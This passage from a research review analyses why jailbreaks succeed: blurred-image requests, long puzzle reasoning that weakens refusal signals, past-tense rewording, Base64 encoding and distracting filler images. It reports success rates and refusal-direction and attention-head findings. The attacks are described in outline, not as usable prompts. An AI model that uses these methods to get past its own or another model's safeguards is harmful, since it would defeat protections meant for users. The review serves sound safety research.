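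When a probe succeeds, it shows that information about harm is present in a form that a simple classifier can read, but not that the model uses this information, as Ouro's refusals make clear. Failure is harder to interpret. These probes had learned to detect harm in typed text, and the early layers might represent harm differently when the text is blurred. In that case, the information may already be present in the early layers, and the deeper layers would be where the model's representation of the image starts to resemble that of typed text.

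We should expect some delay even if the tasks don't compete for capacity, because a model can't recognise that a request is harmful before it has worked out what the request says, and blurred text takes longer to work out. A useful control would be to train a second set of probes on something unrelated to safety, such as whether a text is about cooking or sport. If blurring delayed those probes by the same number of layers, the delay would come from slower reading in general.

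It is also unclear which token the probes read. Song and colleagues write in their main text that it was the last token of the model's response. By then the model has already refused or complied, and a probe trained on such states could partly be detecting which it did. Blurred requests would then look harmless because the model had complied with them, which reverses cause and effect.

Late detection needn't prevent a refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual model in which the difference between harmful and harmless requests was clearest in the middle layers, at layer 9. The change in internal activity that accompanied a refusal was largest in much later layers, and its direction was almost unrelated to that difference. A model organised like this might still be able to refuse after detecting harm late. The delay can explain the jailbreaks only if refusals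 depend on the early layers, an assumption that Song and colleagues take from previous work and do not test.

### Transcribing first and judging second

Probes can only observe a model. Song and colleagues also intervened, with a prompt that made the model work in sequence: transcribe the image, assess whether the transcribed text was harmful, and only then respond. They write the process as

$$P(R,S,T\mid I)=P(T\mid I)\,P(S\mid T)\,P(R\mid S,T),$$

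where $I$ is the image, $T$ the transcription, $S$ the safety judgement and $R$ the response. The formula treats the judgement as depending only on the transcription. That is an idealisation, because the model can still see the blurred image while it judges.

If reading the image interferes with the safety check, doing the reading first should restore the check. When a prompt had Qwen3-VL read the image first, attack success on blurred images fell from 67.4% to about 4%. The prompt caused no false refusals on 300 harmless document questions and improved the answers to them, but it roughly doubled the length of the output.

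Attack success fell further than this explanation can account for, though. Qwen3-VL had complied with 35.1% of the same requests when they were shown in sharp images and 31.4% when they were plain text. If transcription had only removed the difficulty of reading, attack success should have fallen to about a third. The remaining drop of about 30 points must come from something else in the prompt. The obvious candidate is the instruction to check for harm and refuse if the model found any.

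Song and colleagues did not test a plain safety reminder by itself, but two other experiments give some idea of how well it might work. Huang, Zhan and colleagues inserted a short reminder to refuse unsafe content into the reasoning of models attacked with first-person wording. Refusals rose from 11.73% to 83.27% in one model and from 21.92% to 68.27% in another. The attack involved no transcription, so a reminder can clearly greatly increase refusals when the request is easy to read. They don't report how often the reminder made models refuse harmless requests.

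A separate safety check may help much less when the request is hard to read. When Huang, Li and Tang attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet with coded requests, 73.8% succeeded within six attempts. They then added guards, separate copies of the same model instructed to look for unsafe content in the conversation. The guards only had to understand and judge the coded text, not write an answer, yet the success rate within six attempts fell by just 10 percentage points. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the guards cut that chance from 20% to about 16%, stopping only about a fifth of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded.

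This result counts against the part of the overload hypothesis that says composing an answer weakens the safety check. The check improved very little when the model did not have to compose an answer, even when it was explicitly told to look for harm. Either decoding alone was enough to impair the check, or the model had never learned to recognise harm in encoded text. Either would also explain why having the model write out the decoded text first might help more than a reminder.

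Comparing experiments on different models and attacks can only suggest that a demanding task takes capacity away from the safety check. To test this, researchers could give models blurred and sharp images with transcription alone, a reminder alone, both or neither. If the difficulty of reading causes the failures, transcription alone should lower the attack's success rate against Qwen3-VL to about 35% on blurred images and change it little on sharp ones. Even then, transcription could have helped by turning an unfamiliar input into a familiar one, or by giving the model more forward passes before it complied or refused.

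Song and colleagues ruled out one simpler explanation, that blurred images give the model too few tokens. Sharp images are larger and produce more tokens, so they added blank space to the blurred images until both kinds had about the same number. This multiplied the tokens by eight for Qwen3-VL, but attack success rose only from 67.4% to 69.4%. For Doubao, attack success fell from 47.1% to 42.1%. Song and colleagues say this "conclusively proves" that the difficulty of decoding is to blame. That goes too far, because padding a blurred image changes neither how hard it is to read nor how unfamiliar it looks, so the test can't show which of the two matters.

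### The missing experiment

All of these attacks change the harmful request or how it reaches the model. A cleaner test would leave the request in plain words and add an independent task whose difficulty the researchers could vary, like watching for the Xs that Petty, Wells and Brock flashed on a screen.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, came close to testing whether a demanding task takes capacity away from the safety check. They gave eight models 375 harmful and 60 harmless tasks to carry out with simulated tools, such as web search. In one condition the model had to choose the tools itself, and in the other it received the right tool for each step. The table shows how often four of the models refused.

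| Model | Harmful tasks, model chooses tools | Harmful tasks, tools supplied | Harmless tasks, model chooses tools | Harmless tasks, tools supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 27.2% | 70.1% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.5% | 78.1% | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5 | 77.9% | 91.5% | 8.3% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 76.0% | 95.2% | 10.0% | 35.0% |

All eight models refused more harmful tasks when they didn't have to plan. Ma and colleagues attribute the increase to removing the load of choosing tools. That explanation is plausible for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, because its refusals of harmless tasks didn't change. GPT-5-Mini's refusals of harmless tasks rose more than its refusals of harmful ones, so it seems to have become more cautious in general. Supplying the tools also shows what each step will involve, which could make a harmful plan easier to recognise.

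Ma and colleagues varied difficulty more directly by using tasks that needed longer chains of tools, and found no consistent effect on refusals. Some models refused more of the hardest tasks, perhaps because a failure to plan looked like a refusal. The overload hypothesis predicts that refusals fall as difficulty rises, at least until the task is too hard for the model, so these results are some evidence against it. But many of the tasks also concealed their purpose, so the study didn't test plain requests either.

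A proper test needs a good scale of difficulty. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) offers one by measuring how many rules a model can apply at once at a given level of accuracy. Researchers could then set the load at, say, a quarter, half or three quarters of each model's limit. They should look at individual requests as well as averages, since *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) found that load also changes how much requests differ in difficulty.

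The experiment would also need a control for length. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested how far models could count while doing a second task, and included controls of the same length that demanded little work. With these controls, the models could count 0.90 to 1.03 times as far as they could with no second task. Pairing a harmful request with an equally long but undemanding text would similarly show how much of any change comes from length.

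The second task also has to overlap with the decision to refuse. A model can handle two tasks in a prompt one after the other, and it may refuse before starting the second. Rules that apply to every sentence it writes would keep the second task active throughout the answer. The rules would need to be as easy to follow in a refusal as in a helpful answer, because otherwise they might suppress refusals simply by forbidding the usual wording.

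Researchers would also have to include harmless requests and ask the model to restate each request, to check that it had understood. If overload is the cause, refusals of harmful requests should fall as the second task gets harder, even while the model can still restate them. If refusals hold steady until the model can no longer restate the request, the peaks with coded and blurred text probably come from the code and the blur, and the comparison with a distracted listener is much weaker.

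## How long harmless reasoning weakens the refusal signal

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, found that reasoning models were much more likely to comply with a harmful request after a long stretch of harmless reasoning. They attribute this to refusal dilution, in which an internal signal that drives refusal weakens as harmless reasoning accumulates. The request is not blurred or encoded, so difficulty reading it is unlikely to explain the result.

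### The refusal direction

A model's internal state at any token and layer is a long list of numbers, or a vector. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that one direction among these vectors largely controls whether a chat model refuses. To find it, researchers average the internal states over a set of harmful prompts, do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract:

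$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

They then scale $r$ to length one, giving $\hat r$, and measure the refusal signal in a state $h$ by its projection onto that direction:

$$R=h\cdot\hat r.$$

If the state were only two numbers, $h=(3,4)$, and the refusal direction were $\hat r=(1,0)$, the signal would be 3, and the 4 would have no effect on it.

Zhao and colleagues computed this direction for Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model with 40 layers. They tested directions from different layers and token positions and kept the one whose removal reduced refusals most. Removing it raised attack success on harmful requests from 11% to 91%. Adding it to the model's state while the model handled harmless requests cut compliance from 94% to 1%.

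Adding any large vector might stop a model from giving useful answers. Azizi and colleagues therefore compared the refusal direction with a random vector of the same length in a similar test on looped models. The result of removing the direction is harder to attribute to general disruption, because a damaged model should produce worse answers, not more successful harmful ones.

Treating refusal as a single direction is still a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although adding any of them had a similar effect on behaviour. *Minionese* (2026) describes work that found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing. It also describes findings that jailbroken models could still represent a request as harmful. A drop in $R$ therefore needn't mean the model has failed to detect the harm.

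In a reasoning model, part of the refusal is also in the text it writes. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) pushed a small DeepSeek-R1 model's internal state away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it had refused.

| Change to the model | Harmful requests it complied with |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0% |
| Push, with the original reasoning kept | 39% |
| Push, with the reasoning removed | 70% |
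| Push, with new reasoning written under it | 94% |
| No push, but with the reasoning written under the push | 48% |

Removing the original reasoning raised compliance from 39% to 70%, so that reasoning had made the model more resistant. If reasoning can also weaken refusals, its content must matter as well as its length. Reasoning about why a request is harmful probably has the opposite effect to reasoning about a puzzle.

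### Longer reasoning and compliance

Zhao and colleagues began with a pilot experiment on s1-32B, an open reasoning model, using 100 harmful requests. When they cut the reasoning to a short placeholder, the model complied with 27% of the requests. It complied with 51% when it reasoned at its natural length, and with 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason longer.

The increase is large, but the pilot doesn't isolate the effect of harmless text. It apparently involved no puzzle, so the model may have used the extra reasoning to think about the harmful request itself. The prompt for extended reasoning also included a request for detailed step-by-step work, which could encourage a model to be helpful however long it reasons.

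The main attack led models to reason at length about a puzzle, often for more than five minutes, before they answered a harmful request. In tests with 100 requests on four commercial reasoning models, it succeeded 99% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% against o4-mini, 100% against Grok 3 Mini and 94% against Claude Sonnet 4. Three earlier attacks designed for reasoning models succeeded between 5% and 69% of the time against the same models.

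These figures measure the success of the whole attack, so they don't show how much the long reasoning contributed. The prompts also disguised the request as part of the puzzle. Another model rewrote each prompt based on the target's previous answers, trying to make the target reason longer and comply, so the attack had repeated chances to find a wording that worked. (Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers, including its own.) A better test would keep the wording and disguise fixed and change only the length of the puzzle.

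The closest thing to such a test used GPT-5-mini, which has an adjustable reasoning effort setting. On 50 requests, the attack succeeded 72% of the time at minimal effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort. The highest and lowest results differ by four requests, and each figure has a margin of error of about 12 or 13 points, so there is no clear trend.

The attack still worked on nearly three quarters of the requests at minimal effort, which should have protected the model if long reasoning were the main cause. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the disguise and the repeated rewriting account for much of the attack's success. It isn't decisive, because a model with little hidden reasoning can still write out a long solution to the puzzle in its answer, and Zhao and colleagues point out that effort and reasoning length differ.

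### A signal that fades with length

Zhao and colleagues had Qwen3-14B solve a puzzle in a prompt that also contained a request. They kept its full reasoning about the puzzle, about 47,000 tokens, and made five shorter versions by cutting pieces out of the middle. The shortest had about 1,000 tokens. They then measured the refusal signal inside the model at the last token of each version.

The refusal signal for harmful requests weakened as the reasoning got longer, mostly in the later layers, while the signal for harmless requests hardly changed. GPT-OSS-20B, a second open model, showed a similar but smaller decline between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens. Because the puzzle and the request stayed the same, these measurements are much better evidence that length has an effect than the attack success rates are.

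The meaning of the decline depends on where they measured the signal. The versions ended with the reasoning about the puzzle and left out the part where the model went on to consider the request. There is little reason to expect a model to prepare a refusal while it is still working on a puzzle. The signal might recover when the model turns to the request, but this experiment would not show that.

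Something like that happens in ordinary reasoning. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tracked how clearly the internal states of four open models separated prompts they would go on to refuse from prompts they would answer. The separation was high at the first token of the reasoning, dropped through the middle, and rose again at the end. So a weak signal midway through doesn't mean that the model will comply. (They used ordinary harmful and harmless prompts without long puzzles, so the recovery might fail under Zhao and colleagues' attack.)

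*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) found that the refusal signal was strongest partway through the input and weaker at the last token, so measuring it at the last token can miss the peak.

### How dilution would work

Every token of harmless reasoning can take some of an attention head's fixed total weight away from the request. Suppose a request has 10 tokens and a head considers each of them $k$ times as relevant as any other token. If there are $n$ tokens in all, the request's share of the head's attention is

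$$\frac{10k}{10k+(n-10)}.$$

| Tokens in all | Request's share if all tokens are equally relevant ($k=1$) | Request's share if its tokens are 50 times as relevant ($k=50$) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 34% |
| 47,000 | 0.02% | 1% |

In this invented example, an attention head that strongly favours the request can keep attending to it through 1,000 tokens but barely attends to it by 47,000. If such heads supply the refusal signal, the signal should weaken too.

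But a model that complies must still be using the request, because a relevant harmful answer depends on what the user asked for. The dilution explanation therefore has to account for why enough attention to the request remains for answering but too little for refusing. Refusal might depend on different attention heads or need a stronger signal. Without some such difference, dilution would remove the model's ability to answer the request along with its ability to refuse it.

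Zhao and colleagues divided Qwen3-14B's attention weight on the harmful part of the prompt by its weight on the puzzle in the prompt. This ratio fell about 17%, from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000. They interpret the drop as a sign of dilution.

Simple dilution would not change this ratio, however. If $H$ is the set of harmful tokens and $P$ the set of puzzle tokens in the prompt, the ratio for one head is

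$$\frac{\sum_{i\in H}e^{s_i}/Z}{\sum_{i\in P}e^{s_i}/Z}=\frac{\sum_{i\in H}e^{s_i}}{\sum_{i\in P}e^{s_i}},$$

where $s_i$ is a token's relevance score and $Z$ is the total over all the text. More reasoning increases $Z$, which cancels. The ratio can fall only if the scores themselves change so that the puzzle becomes more relevant compared with the request. That is unsurprising after thousands of tokens spent solving it. The result suggests that the model's focus shifted, which could weaken refusals too, but it is a different mechanism from the one in the table. The measurement also stopped at 4,000 tokens, far short of 47,000.

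A model's attention to a harmful request can shift without long reasoning. *Attention Slipping* (2025) found a marked shift in Gemma 2 during an attack that searches for effective strings of tokens. Such shifts may therefore accompany several kinds of successful jailbreaks, whatever causes them.

### Switching off attention heads

Zhao and colleagues then picked out the 60 heads whose attention to the request fell most consistently as the reasoning got longer. Switching off six of these weakened the refusal signal more than switching off six random heads did, and the effect was larger for heads from layers 15 to 23 than for those from deeper layers.

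This is good evidence that the chosen heads help to maintain the refusal signal. It doesn't show that long reasoning weakens refusals through them, because a head can contribute to refusal and attend less to the request as reasoning gets longer without that drop in attention causing jailbreaks. To test whether it does, researchers would have to restore the heads' attention to the request after long reasoning and see whether the model refused again.

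In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) studied guardrails, which are separate models that classify text as safe or unsafe. They multiplied the attention that selected heads paid to a harmful passage in a long text. At the strongest setting, the share of harmful texts caught rose by 6.4 percentage points, while the same change to random heads made almost no difference. Deleting all the harmless text raised detection by 22.5 points, from 47.8% to 70.2%. The selected heads therefore contribute to detection, but increasing their attention produced only a little over a quarter of the gain from deleting the harmless text.

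### Long harmless text without a task

Chen, Wu and Hu also provide the clearest test of dilution. They put short harmful passages into encyclopedia text and lengthened the whole from about 250 words to about 32,000. Average detection across 13 guardrails fell from 76% to 25%. In a comparison set, they filled the same lengths with copies of the harmful passage, so the harmful share did not shrink. Detection then fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore came from the shrinking share of harmful text, and a smaller part came from length.

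A guardrail judges text without also having to solve a puzzle. Diluting the input with other text can evidently still weaken this safety check, which fits poorly with the idea that a second task uses up capacity.

Long harmless text often affects models that answer requests less than it affected the guardrails. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, placed openly harmful requests inside long passages from books and tested 15 models. On average, 100% of the answers were safe with no added text, 96% with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000. They counted an answer as unsafe only if it fully met the harmful request. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, with 55% safe answers at the longest setting. The average should have dropped much further if harmless text always weakened refusals.

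The model answered safely much less often when Fu and colleagues split each request into fragments that it had to combine. Depending on how the fragments fitted together, 52% to 60% of answers were safe with no added text and 40% to 45% with 64,000 tokens added. GPT-OSS-20B could almost always piece together harmless requests split in the same way, so it probably didn't give unsafe answers because it failed to understand the requests.

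With 64,000 tokens of text, GPT-OSS-120B's share of safe answers rose with reasoning effort, from 12% at low effort to 40% at medium and 63% at high. Fu and colleagues suggest that working out the request and recognising its harm may compete for a limited amount of reasoning. This explanation is closer to the distraction hypothesis than dilution is. Unlike dilution, it predicts that extra reasoning makes safe answers more likely, provided the model spends some of it on the request. *RAPO* (2026) found that models devoted a smaller share of their reasoning to safety as attacks grew more complex, and that this share was higher when they refused.

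Other studies of long inputs give mixed results. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that harmless text raised attack success in three of four models (from 23.7% to 58.8% in Llama 3.1 8B). But the position of the request also mattered, and text on a related subject had more effect than unrelated text. The number of harmless tokens alone would not predict either effect. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that attack success in open models from 2024 rose, fell and rose again as the input got longer. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks with tools and up to 200,000 tokens of padding. Refusals rose from about 5% to about 40% in GPT-4.1-nano, fell sharply in Grok 4 Fast and stayed high in GPT-5.

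### Whether refusal fades or drops suddenly

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found that the refusal signal dropped suddenly in several poorly aligned reasoning models, whereas dilution should weaken it gradually. They used a probe to estimate how likely a model was to refuse. The estimate stayed high throughout the reasoning and fell in the last few tokens before the answer. They traced the drop to a small number of attention heads that suppress refusal. Switching off 3% of the heads brought attack success below 10%.

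So in those models, something actively suppressed a refusal signal that had persisted through the reasoning. The two accounts may apply to different models, since Yin and colleagues saw little or no drop in a Qwen3 reasoning model, and Zhao and colleagues made their main measurements on another Qwen3 model. Yin and colleagues also didn't fill the reasoning with puzzles.

A model may also stop refusing before its reasoning gets long. *First Token Matters* (2026) reports that the deepest layers favour an agreeable opening such as "Okay" as soon as reasoning starts, and that this overrides signs of refusal. But the same thing happened when the model went on to answer safely, so this preference alone can't determine the outcome. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that three DeepSeek-R1 models were much less safe with reasoning switched on than off.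 That agrees with the lower end of the s1-32B pilot, but comparing on with off can't show a gradual effect of length.

Ri and colleagues found that reasoning often has little effect on whether a model refuses. A simple classifier using the model's internal state at the first reasoning token ranked a prompt the model would refuse above one it would answer 84% to 95% of the time. The outcome rarely changed once a model had written about a fifth of its reasoning, and forcing it to reason for longer made no difference. Switching reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts. Three of the four models became more compliant, and the other refused more.

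These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that longer reasoning weakens refusal. Longer reasoning could still weaken refusal under attack, where the prompt's wording may make it less certain at the start whether the model will refuse. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) focused on prompts that the model refused on some attempts but not others, and found that the written reasoning influenced whether the model refused these prompts.

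### Distraction before the judgement

Petty, Wells and Brock's students watched for Xs while they listened to the speech, so the two tasks competed for their attention. In Zhao and colleagues' attack, the model finishes the puzzle before it takes up the request, and each new token then gets a full forward pass. A closer human comparison would be someone who reads a request, does crosswords for an hour and then answers the request without thinking again about what it was for.

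Even that comparison is loose, because a person might have forgotten the request, whereas the model can still attend to its exact words. The puzzle leaves behind a large amount of text, which can draw attention away from the request, and a tendency to treat the whole prompt as a puzzle. Neither effect requires a second task to use up capacity during the safety check. With blurred images, harm becomes detectable only in deeper layers. This case is closer to the original idea of distraction, because the model has to read and judge in the same forward passes.

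The published results also cover only the rising side of the inverted U. Compliance in s1-32B rose at each of its three reasoning lengths. The refusal signal in Qwen3-14B declined up to 47,000 tokens, but Zhao and colleagues did not report attack success at those longer lengths, so their results would not show a later fall in success if the model eventually lost track of the request.

Studies of long inputs contain hints of such a fall. Shah and colleagues found that Mistral 7B refused less often as they added more harmless text, but attack success fell from 58% to 54.5%, apparently because the model was getting worse at the harmful tasks. Grok 4 Fast refused less often with 200,000 tokens of padding than with none, but by that length its score on harmless tasks had dropped to zero.

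## Explanations that do not need distraction

More difficult prompts could jailbreak a model more often even if the model never runs short of capacity. Safety training may have missed the kind of input the attacker uses, or the prompt may encourage an answer more strongly than a refusal. The request may also no longer look harmful, so a safety check would not flag it.

### Inputs that safety training missed

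*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes many jailbreaks to mismatched generalisation. A model learns to read from a very large and varied body of text but learns to refuse from far fewer examples, so it can understand some inputs that are unlike anything it has learned to refuse.

Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. They sent 32 harmful requests to models from early 2023 and labelled the answers by hand. GPT-4 gave a harmful, on-topic answer to 3% of the plain requests, compared with 34% when both the request and the answer had to be in Base64. It refused all the other Base64 requests, so it could evidently read Base64.

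Unfamiliar input alone was not enough, though. When only the request was in Base64, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to three of the 32 requests, compared with one in plain text. Wei and colleagues suggest that what a model has already written influences whether it refuses, and an encoded answer would interfere with that influence.

Changing the tense of a request is a cleaner example, because it doesn't make the request harder to read in any obvious way. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) reworded 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests and 57% of the reworded ones on the first attempt. With 20 attempts, each using a new rewording, the figure reached 88% (or 65% according to a second judge model).

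They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 of the requests and tested it on the other 50. The rest of the training data consisted of ordinary conversations.

| Refusals in the training data | Past-tense attack success | Borderline harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

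If GPT-3.5 had lacked the capacity to check past-tense requests, a few hundred examples would probably not have supplied it. Some of the improvement may be general caution, since the model also refused more harmless requests. The best evidence against this is the 2% mixture, where attack success fell by 50 points while wrong refusals rose by only three. A comparison model trained on the same number of present-tense refusals would have provided stronger evidence. *PAST2HARM* (2026) reports a similar gap in models that also handle images and attributes it to refusal data written mostly in the present tense.

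Safety training can protect a model against one kind of attack but not others. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. The model resisted every role-play attack they tried, and even refused a harmless request written as role-play, but the Base64 attack succeeded on 38% of the requests.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model resists when each is used alone. A combined attack is less like the training examples, but it is also usually harder to process, so this test can't separate unfamiliarity from overload.

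### A peak without competition for capacity

Unfamiliarity can produce an inverted U by itself. Let $x$ measure how far an input is from ordinary text. For a given request, suppose refusal training works up to a limit $a$, and the model can read the input up to a higher limit $b$. The attack succeeds only when $a<x\le b$.

These limits will differ between requests. Let $F_a(x)$ be the share of requests for which refusal training has stopped working at $x$, and $F_b(x)$ the share that the model can no longer read. If the two limits are independent, the success rate is

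$$A(x)=F_a(x)\,\big(1-F_b(x)\big).$$

In an invented example, a mild code defeats refusal training for 40% of requests and makes 5% unreadable to the model, so it succeeds 38% of the time. A moderate code defeats refusal training for 75% and makes 20% unreadable, so it succeeds 60% of the time. A heavy code defeats refusal training for 95% but makes 90% unreadable, so it succeeds 9.5% of the time. Reading and refusing don't compete for anything in this example. The calculation assumes only that, as the code gets heavier, refusal training stops working before the model stops being able to read the requests.

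The early results fit this account, although Wei and colleagues did not arrange them as a curve. The Base64 attack that worked on GPT-4 mostly confused the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which neither refused nor gave a harmful answer to 91% of requests. GPT-4 did the same with 62% of requests in ROT13, a simple letter cipher. It refused only 22% of the ROT13 requests, far fewer than in Base64, but it also gave fewer harmful answers (16%).

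Harder codes are usually also rarer, so a fall in refusals before the peak is no better than the peak itself for distinguishing overload from unfamiliarity. A useful experiment would have to vary difficulty and familiarity separately.

### Instructions that outweigh refusal

Wei and colleagues' other explanation is competing objectives. Developers train a model to be safe, but also to continue text plausibly and to follow instructions. An attacker can write a prompt for which a refusal would violate an instruction or be an unlikely continuation of the text.

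One of their attacks told GPT-4 not to use the usual wording of a refusal, and it complied with 25% of the harmful requests. When they inverted the rules to invite an apology, GPT-4 complied with none. The two sets of rules were about equally long and complicated, so load is a poor explanation for the difference. Dictating an enthusiastic opening to the answer also worked better than dictating a neutral greeting (22% against 6%), but the test used 32 requests, so that gap could be due to chance.

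The effect of competing objectives could easily be mistaken for distraction. A demanding second task usually comes with its own instructions, and each one may make the model more likely to answer. The load tasks in Upadhayay and colleagues' experiment may have worked partly in this way.

But this explanation doesn't account for the effect of blurring, because Song and colleagues used the same role-play instructions at every resolution.

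### Requests that no longer look harmful

A disguised request can get past a safety check that is working normally. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that rewording requests in the future tense succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 88% and 53% for the past tense. Load can't explain the difference, because a question about the future is no easier to read than one about the past. The two researchers suggest that refusal training may contain more requests about the future or hypothetical events, or that questions about the past sound like harmless history.

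The results by topic give some support to the second suggestion, disguise. For most models, past-tense requests about hacking and fraud nearly always succeeded. Requests for harassment or sexual content succeeded less often, probably because they contain more words that identify them as harmful.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for different kinds of failure inside Llama-3.1-8B. It measured two signals just before the model began its answer. One separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the other is the refusal direction. The table shows both signals for successful jailbreak prompts.

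| Attack | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking the model to adopt a persona | Present | Suppressed |
| Rewording the request | Suppressed | Present |
| Hiding the request in computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Competing objectives would explain the persona result, since the harm signal was present but the refusal signal was not. For reworded requests, the missing harm signal suggests that the rewording disguised the harm. The model complied with these requests even though the refusal signal was present, so that signal can't have determined the outcome. Hiding a request in code could suppress both signals because the code was hard to process or because it was unlike the inputs in safety training.

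The harm signal returned once the model began writing its answer, strongly for the persona and rewording attacks and more weakly for the code attack. This counts against the idea that composing an answer leaves too little capacity to recognise harm. However, the signal may have returned because the model had just written openly harmful text, which is easier to recognise than a disguised request.

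Kirch, Field and Casper (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, also concluded that jailbreaks work in several ways. They collected 10,800 attempts using 35 methods against Gemma-7B-IT and trained probes to predict success from the model's internal activity. A simple probe was right 93% of the time on methods it had seen in training, but only 64% on average for a method left out, where guessing would score 50%. This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because some methods succeeded far more often than others and a probe could have done well just by recognising the method. Such a probe would fail on a new method even if all jailbreaks exploited the same weakness.

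### Attacks named after distraction

Several research groups explain their own attacks as distraction, though not all of them varied the distraction separately from the request.

*Distract Large Language Models for Automatic Jailbreak Attack* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that places a harmful request inside an elaborate, unrelated task, then tells the model to drop that task and concentrate on the request. A second model wrote the prompts. The table shows success rates on 50 requests when the second model received guidance on both parts of the attack or only one.

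| Guidance for writing the prompts | Llama-2 | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hide the request, then refocus on it | 34% | 34% |
| Refocus only | 2% | 34% |
| Hide only | 36% | 8% |

In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, hiding the request mattered for Llama-2, while refocusing the model mattered for ChatGPT. Hiding a request gives the model a second task and also makes the request less conspicuous, so either effect could explain the Llama-2 result. Xiao and colleagues did not vary how demanding the second task was.

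The ChatGPT result seems to be the opposite of what overload predicts, because an instruction to abandon the second task should reduce the load. But the result may have little to do with refusals. Xiao and colleagues report that without refocusing, answers often got mixed up with the surrounding story, so many may have been useless.

They also found that a reminder to respond responsibly cut the success of their best prompts against ChatGPT from 66.7% to 20.7%. The prompts still included the second task, which suggests that the model had enough capacity left to refuse.

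Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) came closer to varying distraction itself in *Distraction is All You Need for Multimodal Large Language Model Jailbreaking*. They hypothesised that complex images increase a model's processing burden and weaken its defences. They split each of 750 harmful requests into less obviously harmful parts, turned the parts into images, and placed other images beside them. The table shows GPT-4o's results.

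| Images in the prompt | Attack success |
| --- | --- |
| Whole request | 3.2% |
| Request in 3 parts | 18.8% |
| Request in 6 parts | 29.9% |
| Request in 9 parts | 27.5% |
| 3 parts and 9 images of random noise | 20.0% |
| 3 parts and 9 copies of one photograph | 24.7% |
| 3 parts and 9 similar photographs | 32.5% |
| 3 parts and 9 contrasting photographs | 43.7% |

Splitting the request disperses it, so that no single part looks as harmful as the whole. The increase from 3.2% to 18.8% therefore needs no distraction. (The small drop between six parts and nine is within the range of chance, so it isn't evidence of an inverted U.)

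The rows with extra images are much better evidence for distraction, because the request stayed in the same three parts. Nine contrasting photographs more than doubled the success rate, while nine noise images hardly changed it. The number of images can't explain that difference, and unfamiliarity in any simple sense can't either, because random noise is stranger than a photograph.

Disguise is still a possible explanation, because a collection of varied photographs may make the whole prompt look like a harmless exercise, and photographs chosen for their similarity may have hinted at the topic. Yang, Fan and colleagues also describe their images as distracting and as unlike the model's safety training, but they don't separate the two effects.

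In *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced the photographs with images of unrelated quiz questions. They tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL and varied the number of filler questions, keeping each request in three parts.

| Filler questions | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model | 30-billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
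| 0 | 30.5% | 27.2% | 56.5% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 34.8% | 53.9% |
| 6 | 38.7% | 44.1% | 55.6% |
| 9 | 48.1% | 52.7% | 57.6% |
| 12 | 45.1% | 44.9% | 55.6% |
| 15 | 45.1% | 46.8% | 57.7% |

Filler clearly raised the attack's success rate against the two smaller models but made no difference against the largest. The attack succeeded against the largest model more than half the time with no filler, although Chen, Xu and colleagues write that it is ineffective without filler.

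The content of the filler had a similar pattern of effects. Questions chosen to be as unrelated as possible to the harmful request beat randomly chosen ones by 48.1% to 37.2% in the smallest model and by 52.7% to 48.1% in the middle one. In the largest, random questions did slightly better (58.4% to 57.6%). Chen, Xu and colleagues attribute the advantage of unrelated questions to the cognitive load of handling many different subjects. They also mention a simpler possibility, that a random question may touch on the harmful topic and alert the model.

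The filler hardly gave the model a second task, because the prompt identified the images to concentrate on and described the others as not essential. The position of the three parts also affected success, which a simple measure of total load would not predict. With nine filler questions present throughout, moving the parts to the front lowered success in the middle model from 52.7% to 35.7%.

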